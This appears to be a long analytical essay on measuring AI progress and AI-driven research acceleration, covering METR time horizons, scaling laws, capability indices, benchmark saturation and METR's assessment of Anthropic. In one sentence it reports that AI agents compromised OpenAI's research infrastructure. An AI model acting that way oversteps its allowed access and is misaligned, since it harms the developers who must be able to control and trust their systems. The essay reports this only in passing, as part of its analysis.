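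In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Anthropic presents it as work that would not otherwise have happened, so it was probably not worth four years of an engineer's time, though it was clearly worth doing once Claude could do it.

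Kwa's more detailed model, which separates important code from unimportant code, also gives a lower figure. If researchers used to split their coding time equally between the two and now produce eight times as much code, the model implies that AI makes them about 23 times as fast at writing unimportant code but only 2.8 times as fast at writing important code. Uplift is then about 2.5.

Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, agrees that a twofold uplift is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on a single measure. Rush suggests that agents might write 1.5 times as many lines as people to do the same job, and that about half of the code might have very little value. That would leave roughly 2.5 times as much useful code, and an uplift of only 1.6.

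Kwa's method also leaves out AI's help with the rest of the job, such as reading papers or interpreting results. If AI makes that work just 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2. The calculation suggests that a large gain in labour is quite likely, but its assumptions are too uncertain to show whether the gain is closer to 1.5 or 3.

### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure that covers far more than code. According to IT之家, the company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 task types, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carry out each type, and a separate Claude judge rated it on Epoch AI's scale from AL0 to AL5.

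In August, Claude led about 26% of the work with a person supervising (AL4), up from under 1% in February. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously (AL5), but more than 90% of it had reached at least AL3, the level at which AI does large pieces under close direction.

The jump from under 1% to 26% probably makes the change look more sudden than it was. If many tasks were just below AL4, a modest improvement in the model could have moved them all up to it. Roughly two thirds of the work was at AL3 in August, so the index could jump again without research speeding up by a comparable amount.

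The percentage also depends on how Anthropic weights the tasks. Claude might lead a quarter of the listed task types but account for a much larger or smaller share of the hours or the value. A sample of written records will also miss some kinds of work. An agent repairing a broken training run leaves a long trail of messages, while two researchers who abandon a bad idea over lunch may leave none. Choosing what to work on is still mostly a human job, so a sample that underrepresents it would make research look more automated than it is.

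### Activity and progress

Measures of activity can reveal little about progress, as an episode at OpenAI shows. On 7 August, the company found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and restricted work on it to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved most of it to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop, so the total hardly changed and would not have revealed the cut on its own.

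Counts of experiments have a similar limitation. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power for Astra-class reinforcement learning went to runs that tested new safety and security measures, after OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Those runs may have been worth doing, but each would add as much to the count as an experiment that led to a better training method.

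The records can't show what caused the increase in activity either. During the months when agents improved, OpenAI also got more chips and researchers were learning how to use the agents. To separate these effects, a laboratory could give some randomly chosen teams a new model a few weeks before the others and compare what they achieved. It would still have to decide how to measure achievement, and a few weeks may be too short to find out whether a research idea works.

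OpenAI describes much of AI research as trying to get an improvement into one of its core models. A record of those improvements would be much closer to a measure of discovery than lines of code are. It could list each change that reached a core training run, how much the change helped, how long it took from the first idea, and whether a person or an agent proposed it. OpenAI's November report includes an internal capability index among its measures of output, but a rising index doesn't show how much of the improvement came from agents.

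Companies might reasonably refuse to publish such a list, because competitors could learn from it which methods work. Outside evaluators could examine it without making it public. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access to internal data comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have.

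## Why test scores and trend lines predict capabilities poorly

A laboratory's records describe existing models. To judge how soon the self-improvement loop might speed up, people also have to predict what the next model will be able to do. Developers can predict very accurately how well it will guess the next piece of text, but its skills are much harder to predict.

### What scaling laws predict

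A model's loss is its average error when it predicts text, and a scaling law is a formula that gives the loss for a training run of a certain size. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and arrived at

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The constant 1.69 estimates the error that would remain however large the model, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. With 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Multiplying both by ten takes about 100 times the compute and brings the loss down to 1.81.

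Such formulas hold over a very wide range. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

Forecasting a model's loss doesn't establish what the model will be able to do. Reducing loss from 1.94 to 1.81 takes a hundredfold increase in compute and raises the probability the model typically gives the correct next token from about 14% to about 16%. These figures don't show whether the larger model can fix a bug or plan an experiment.

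### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked. On three-digit addition, for example, scores stayed near zero as models grew, then rose sharply. It calls these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models.

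*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that sharp rises in test scores often come from the scoring method. An addition test usually gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. If a model independently gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability *p*, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*^5. As *p* rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. When the researchers gave partial credit, the sudden jumps became smooth curves. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

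This makes the jumps less mysterious, but not much easier to forecast. Someone who needs a working program gets little from one that is 90% right. To predict when a model will produce working programs, a forecaster would have to know how many parts must all be right and how quickly the model is improving at each, and this is rarely known for real tasks. OpenAI did predict GPT-4's pass rate on some simple programming problems, using models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute. But it also reported a task on which models had been getting worse as they grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

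### How small gains compound in agents

An agent has to get many steps right in a row. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the job, the agent completes a 100-step job with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, it completes the job about 90% of the time.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length of job completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
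| 90% | 35% | almost 0% | almost 0% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | almost 0% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

On a test of single steps, the rise from 99% to 99.9% would look like a small gain on a benchmark already close to its maximum score, but it raises an agent's chance of finishing a 1,000-step job from almost zero to more than a third. The last column also suggests why the length of the tasks that agents can do might grow exponentially, since that length doubles each time the error rate halves.

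Agents can repair their mistakes. If an agent that is 99% reliable on each step catches and fixes nine errors out of ten, only one step in a thousand leaves an uncorrected error, and the agent completes a 100-step job about 90% of the time. Learning to check its work this well helps the agent as much as making a tenth as many mistakes would, but a test of single steps would miss the improvement.

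AI models' failures are less random than they would be if every task were a string of equally risky steps. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a time horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If all the steps were equally risky, it would rarely succeed on all six attempts at a task, since the chance of that is less than 2% when each attempt has a 50% chance of success. So success depends heavily on what a task requires, and some of the progress probably comes from models learning a missing skill rather than slipping up less often.

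Recent forecasts of agents' performance mostly use other test scores instead of the loss. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, April 2026) compared the time horizons of 19 models with an aggregate of their scores on other tests. Among the 14 reasoning models, the aggregate explained nearly 98% of the variation in time horizons. Donahue predicted about 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which had no published horizon yet. METR later estimated at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours (The Decoder, *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*). The prediction was good as far as anyone can tell, but a prediction of 10 or 50 hours would also have fallen inside the interval.

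### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's method has four steps:

1. Pay skilled people to do each task, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody succeeds, or nobody tries, have an expert estimate the time.
2. Run the model on every task several times, and score each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the time people need.
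4. Find the task length at which the curve passes through 50%.

The curve, which METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out in full, is equivalent to

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimated h at 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The model's 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. With these values, the curve predicts a success rate of 60% on six-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks.

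The horizon measures difficulty. It doesn't mean that Opus 4.6 works for 12 hours on its own, and agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete.

### From seven months to four

In March 2025, METR found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated the trend again with a set expanded from 170 tasks to 228.

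| Models included | Task set | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Original | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023 | Expanded | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 10 times |
| Since 2024 | Expanded | 89 days | 17 times |

Growth looks faster when the trend starts later, which suggests that progress really did speed up. But it also looks faster on the expanded task set, even though mostly the same models were tested on both sets. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

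A forecast depends heavily on the trend chosen. A month of full-time work is about 160 hours, or 3.7 doublings from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026. On the expanded tasks, the trend since 2024 would reach 160 hours in January 2027, the trend since 2023 in June 2027, and the trend since 2019 in February 2028.

Short stretches of the trend also predict poorly. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the horizon was doubling every 135 days that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024. Even so, it was well short of the eight hours he had thought very fast progress might bring by then. Six months later, the estimated horizon jumped from about 5 hours to 12 between two models released two and a half months apart.

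METR updated its chart in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's report that the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

### Running out of hard tasks

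The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 has a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes this wide range to a nearly saturated benchmark. At one doubling every four months, the interval covers more than a year of progress.

A good estimate needs tasks on both sides of the horizon. None of the 228 tasks was longer than about 30 hours, and the fitted curve predicts that Opus 4.6 would succeed more than a third of the time even at that length. With so few failures at the top, a single task can move the result. METR's Joel Becker told Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that adding or removing one could turn what was then an estimate of 14.5 hours into 8 or 20. (METR later corrected a statistical mistake, which brought the estimate down to 12.)

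The analyst's choices matter as well. METR tried several changes that seemed reasonable, along with one experiment in which it altered the data.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Pretend the model passed every task under 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| Correct for errors in the human times | 7.6 hours |
| Leave out the publicly available tasks | 7.2 hours |
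| Leave out public tasks and correct for errors | 5.3 hours |

The second row seems absurd because better results lower the 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks, and the formula can only fit those failures by flattening the whole curve, which keeps it above 50% for longer. Without those failures, the curve falls more steeply and crosses 50% sooner. The 80% horizon nearly doubles in the same experiment, so the model seems more reliable even though its 50% horizon makes it look less capable.

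The human completion times are also rough. METR estimates that one person's time is usually within a factor of three of the true value, and an expert's guess within a factor of four. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had times from people who had done them. With this much noise, the longest times tend to be overestimates, which would inflate the horizons of the best models. METR's correction for this is an extrapolation, and METR could not rule out anything from no effect to a 60% reduction in those horizons.

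For Mythos Preview, METR reported only the lower limit of 16 hours and marked any measurement above it as unreliable. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on the successor model, Mythos 5, and could not establish an upper limit. It judged Mythos 5 to be roughly on trend, partly because of evidence that Anthropic had shared. Because METR was by then using the trend to help interpret the model, the result could add little evidence for the trend.

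Longer tasks are expensive to build. At METR's minimum of $50 an hour, timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers could take that much time away from their jobs.

### Criticisms of the method, and METR's replies

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, the harshest critique of the chart, argues that the tasks are contrived, the human times are inflated, and the result shows almost nothing about whether AI could replace knowledge workers.

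The objection about tasks is hard to dispute, and much of it comes from METR's own paper. A program scores each task, the work involves no colleagues or competitors, and one mistake seldom ruins it. In the original study, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than real work and says an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do a professional's day of work. It also found that horizons grew exponentially in other fields, though their lengths differed greatly between fields.

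The November update adds more open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit those from the shadow evaluations, in which agents had a question but no score to aim at.

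Witkin also objects to how METR timed people. Each task had only about three successful timings, mostly by people from METR's professional network, and hourly pay gave them a reason to work slowly, although they could earn bonuses for speed. On jobs from METR's own codebase, its engineers were 5 to 18 times as fast as the people it had hired to be timed. METR says its times are probably too long for an expert who knows the project, and suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

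METR's supporters point out that if every task time were ten times too long, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would not change. Witkin replies that the error may grow with the length of the task, because an expert saves more time on a long job than on a short one. Suppose a task's true length is proportional to its measured length raised to the power 0.8. Every doubling of the measured horizon is then only 0.8 of a true doubling, so a 131-day doubling time becomes 164 days. That would still be far too fast to reassure people who worry about the chart.

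A reanalysis published in late November mostly supports METR on the trend and Witkin on the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, the measured times for hard tasks would be too short, and horizons would have grown faster than METR's chart shows.

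Some tasks may also have leaked into training data. Witkin could identify 35 of the 46 families that supplied most of the original tasks, and 11 of those 35 had public solutions. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that it lists publicly, most models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%. Nearly all of that drop came from four RE-Bench tasks, which Opus 4.5 had passed at most half the time and Opus 4.6 passed at least 86% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect a model's horizon.

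METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for a model by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) let the data determine the relationship instead, and their version predicted results on unseen tasks better. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

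In METR's recordings of tasks that took 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer, so the recorded time is a poor measure of the work itself. The best models passed through this range of task lengths in 2023 and 2024, and some of their apparent progress in those years may have been easy to achieve. This can't explain the fast growth since then, which was on longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend.

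### One scale from many benchmarks

A capability index covers far more kinds of test than METR's tasks do. The Epoch Capabilities Index compares models that have taken different benchmarks with a formula much like METR's:

score of model *m* on benchmark *b* = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the known scores.

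Suppose α is 1 for both an easy benchmark and a hard one, and a model scores 82% on the easy one and 18% on the hard one. Its capability is then 1.5 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 1.5 units below the hard one's, so the hard benchmark is 3 units harder. If an old model scores 62% on the easy benchmark and a new model scores 62% on the hard one, the new model is 3 units more capable, even though the two models have no benchmark in common.

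These units depend on the assumed shape of σ, which determines how many units separate a score of 50% from one of 62%, and does so in the same way for every benchmark. A different S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and rank the models in nearly the same order, but with different gaps between them. Nobody has an independent measure of capability to show which gaps are right. An index can therefore give good evidence that one model is better than another, but much weaker evidence that this year's improvement was twice as large as last year's.

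The choice of benchmarks also affects the gaps. Researchers build new tests to separate the current best models, and many recent tests cover mathematics, coding and reasoning, the subjects laboratories have trained for hardest. Models that are especially good at these subjects will appear to have improved more overall than they have. If newer tests also separate models more sharply, part of that change can appear in the fit as faster progress, unless every benchmark follows the assumed curve.

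Time horizons have the same problem, even though hours are a real unit. The horizon rose from about 5 hours for Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6, which in hours is a larger gain than all earlier progress combined. That seems wrong for two versions of one product released within months of each other. In doublings, the same step was only about 1.3 of the more than 14 since GPT-2, whose horizon was around two seconds. But counting doublings also rests on a judgement, that equal multiples of time are equal gains in ability.

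Converting capability to another scale can turn a steady rise into an accelerating one, so a forecaster has to justify the choice of scale before drawing conclusions from the curve's shape. This choice also affects the growth models, where a small change in r determines whether growth accelerates or fades.

It's also unclear how well an index predicts useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

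*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons that forecasters derive from the index with what OpenAI and Google report from their own work. At an 80% success rate, the derived horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight because they compare an extrapolation with figures from two companies that count success differently. A large gap is still believable, since OpenAI estimated that in October its agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, whereas METR's week-long horizon implies a success rate of about 50% on tasks more than ten times as long.

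If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, it would delay a forecast by a fixed amount, about five doublings or 18 months at METR's latest rate. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the delay will keep growing, though four months is a short period to judge from.

### Saturation

MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was useful for about three years. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Since 2024, the best models have all scored between 88% and 93%, close to the highest score a model can legitimately get, since some of the questions contain errors.

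The best AI score on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 100% in eight months. The test belongs to a series created by François Chollet, the critic of the intelligence explosion, and requires a model to work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments by acting in them. People could solve every environment when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% that November, a result that ARC Prize verified and that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

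Nobody could have drawn a useful trend line through those scores in March. On the formula above, with α equal to 1, a model that would score 1% in the long run is 4.6 units below the benchmark's difficulty, and one that would score 0.01% is 9.2 units below. A test would need at least hundreds of questions to tell them apart, and most models would get nearly all of them wrong. The top of the scale has the same problem, because a score of 100% doesn't show how far a model's ability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty.

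A harder test would solve this if it were built in time. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can forecast benchmark scores for the AIs of 2027 or 2035, because the benchmarks that would challenge them haven't been built. METR tried to get around this by charting progress on a scale that doesn't end at 100%, but it still needs tasks hard enough to make the models fail.

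### What forecasters can't see

GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% also depended on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the model scored 70.3%, less than the 79% Mowshowitz gives for Claude Fable 5.2. The difference between the setups is much larger than the difference between the models, so the ranking could depend on who put more work into the setup.

Elicitation is the process of getting a model to perform at its best, and an **elicitation gap** is how far a particular test result falls short of that. The gap can stay hidden for months after release, until someone finds a better scaffold or prompt. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled a fixed model's score on SWE-bench this way. Scaffolds don't always matter so much. When METR moved to new evaluation software, GPT-4o's time horizon on the original tasks fell from 9.2 minutes to 6, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122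 minutes to 164. On the expanded tasks, the three models METR compared got almost the same results with the old and new software. But both setups were general-purpose, and neither was a serious attempt to get the most out of one model.

**Compute used at run time** can change a score just as much. If an agent solves a problem on 20% of attempts, and a reliable test can pick out a correct answer, the agent will solve the problem 89% of the time when given ten independent attempts. The higher figure is realistic for code that has to pass a test, but not for a research question, where nobody can easily tell which of the ten answers is right. METR limits the tokens and time for each attempt and checks whether the model had enough, but a company with more to gain could use far more of both.

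Forecasters also rarely know what a company trained its model to do. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, which is true of most benchmarks. A company that trains a model on thousands of tasks resembling a benchmark will raise the model's score without using the benchmark itself, and perhaps without making the model much better at anything else. This could partly explain the RE-Bench result for Opus 4.6, since METR notes that the model is unusually good at optimisation tasks in general. Such training isn't dishonest, but it weakens the link between the score and the broader ability that forecasters want to predict.

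Public charts also omit some models and include others only after a delay. METR warns that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models, and in early September the chart still had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March and added it to the chart on 8 May. If the longest time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 1.4 in two months. The models a company's own researchers use may be even further ahead.

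Outside evaluators with access to a laboratory can see more of this, but they can't always share it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

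## Has overall AI progress sped up, and is AI the cause?

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, based largely on the company's internal data. METR concluded that the models were probably improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. It also warned that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted was open to several interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

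METR's work took eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which it used mostly for data analysis. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. It did see their scores and the dates when most employees got access to them. Those dates show when a model could start helping with its successor, which may be long before the public hears of the model.

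Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summed up the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's claim is narrower and covers only well-specified tasks, where a program or a person can grade the result. Most of the team agreed on a factor of two, but METR said that 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

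### The slope of Anthropic's index

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few results link it to the public index, so a score on one can't be compared directly with a score on the other. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to its scores over time, one before a chosen date and one after, and divides their slopes:

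acceleration = slope after the break / slope before the break

When METR placed the break in October 2025, it estimated that Anthropic's progress was 1.9 times as fast after the break as before it, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. On METR's chart, the later slope is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier slope of about 15.

The interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it accounts for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. When METR changed other parts of the analysis, such as the assumed spread of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. The later slope also depends most on the newest scores, which are the least certain because the benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

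Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

An unusually slow baseline would also exaggerate the speed-up, and METR lists this as one reason its estimate might be too high. If Anthropic's normal pace was 18 points a year and its progress was unusually slow before October 2025, then 29 points a year is a 1.6-fold speed-up, not 1.9-fold.

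### One jump or a faster trend

Before METR's assessment, much of the argument was about one model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* pointed out that Anthropic seemed to have made half a year's normal progress in two months, and asked whether a faster trend had begun. But Mythos models are larger than Opus models, so Mythos Preview might have given Anthropic's scores a one-time boost, after which they would keep rising at the old rate.

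Results for the next Opus model, Opus 4.7, seemed to support this second view. When Anthropic released the model, it reported that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the earlier trend. At the time, Anthropic estimated that trend at 13.6 points a year, so the gap was about five months' progress. Opus 4.7 was only 1 point above the same trend, within the margin of error.

A single jump in scores can easily look like a faster trend. Suppose scores rise steadily by 15 points a year, plus one jump of 6 points halfway through the latest year. If the models are spread evenly over that year, a straight line fitted to their scores has a slope of 24 points a year, which is 1.6 times the old rate, even though the underlying rate hasn't changed. Only models from well after the jump can show whether scores have returned to the old rate.

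METR had scores for some later models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that one could still argue from the public models alone for a single step at Mythos and no other change, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

The two explanations can both be partly right. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude redraw METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos fits well if the slope also rises to about 1.6 times its earlier value. The multiple is 1.7 if researchers are assumed to need ten weeks to get some use out of Mythos Preview. Opus models on their own rose even faster than the Mythos line, at nearly 35 points a year, perhaps because Anthropic could train them on output from the larger model. That kind of catching up can't last, since Opus would soon overtake Mythos. All of these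 lines are fitted to a handful of points with wide error bars, but a lasting rise to 1.6 or 1.7 times the earlier slope would still be large.

Outside Anthropic, the jump looked smaller. In spring 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell, and noted that outsiders' estimates put Mythos Preview on trend on Epoch AI's public index. Those estimates converted Anthropic's own scores to the public scale, so they aren't independent evidence. They do show that a model can be ahead of its own company's trend and no better than expected for the industry. The result also depends on which ability is measured. On an index built only from cybersecurity tests, Epoch AI found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead.

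### The public index

Epoch AI's main index had already sped up once, in April 2024, when the best score began growing 90% faster. METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster that October. Epoch AI notes that the speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which laboratories train with much more reinforcement learning. AI agents are very unlikely to have caused it, because early reasoning models such as o1-preview failed almost all of the RE-Bench tasks. A new training method can therefore nearly double the pace by itself.

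The index may now be rising faster again. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. A year later, Epoch AI reported in its newsletter that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra, and soon after that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. The 20-point gain in a year from Gemini 3 Pro to Fable 5.2 is about 1.4 times the trend since September 2024, which is about 14 points a year.

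That comparison uses only two models. The confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4, and with that uncertainty alone, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.1 to 1.6. But the 14-point trend already includes most of the latest year, so the increase over the earlier period is probably somewhat larger than the ratio suggests.

The record score across all companies can also start rising faster without any company speeding up, because a fast-improving company overtakes a slower one. Todd describes a similar effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic came to account for more of the total, combined growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to an annualised eightfold in early 2026.

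OpenAI also has an internal capability index, but a point on its scale doesn't measure the same amount of progress as a point on Anthropic's. A steeper slope at one company therefore wouldn't show that its models were improving faster than the other's. Each index can be used only to compare a company's rate of progress with its own earlier rate.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's progress is twice as fast as before, other causes alone would have raised the pace to 1.2 times the old one, and AI would have added the other 0.8. Progress would then be 40% slower without AI, which means AI would be making it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

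The 80% is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic redacted the main reasons for it. What remains public is mostly METR's view of the alternatives.

**Training compute** is the easiest to check, and METR is confident that its growth did not accelerate. More chips could still have sped up progress, because a laboratory that can run more experiments may find better methods sooner. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic paid well above its usual prices for $5 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter. Much of that compute may have gone to serving customers.

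**Hiring** is harder to rule out. According to dprkay, METR quotes 11 Anthropic researchers, two of whom mention hiring, one as the biggest factor. But Anthropic was also adding staff during the earlier period, so the old rate of progress already includes the effect of hiring. Hiring can explain an acceleration only if the staff began to grow faster or the new people were unusually good.

**New training methods** are the most serious rival explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, the writer nostalgebraist observes that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when they did so by a similar factor and overtook OpenAI's. If agents had doubled the rate of progress a second time, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't. Each company's rate has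 doubled only once. Anthropic's doubling could simply be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later than at OpenAI.

METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. They disagree about what has kept the pace up since then. nostalgebraist can point out that OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, without any help from agents in 2024, so the fact that Anthropic's has lasted doesn't by itself show that AI is responsible.

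The shape of the trend might eventually help identify the cause. A new method should produce two straight lines with one break between them, while a loop in which each model speeds up work on the next should produce a curve that keeps getting steeper. Epoch AI fits both shapes when it tests for acceleration. Anthropic has only about a year of scores since the break, which is too little to choose between them. dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old one, which would favour the loop. But dprkay also suggests that the index may tend to form straight lines regardless, because researchers write new benchmarks in response to the latest models.

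Interviews provide more direct evidence of how AI might speed up research. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. Agents would be expected to have this effect on research that consists mostly of small steps. However, staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration this effect explained, and one favored a non-AI factor that is redacted in the public version.

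Most of AI's benefit to AI development so far comes from people getting more done, and METR did not find that the self-improvement loop runs without them. Researchers described "signs of life", but AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training.

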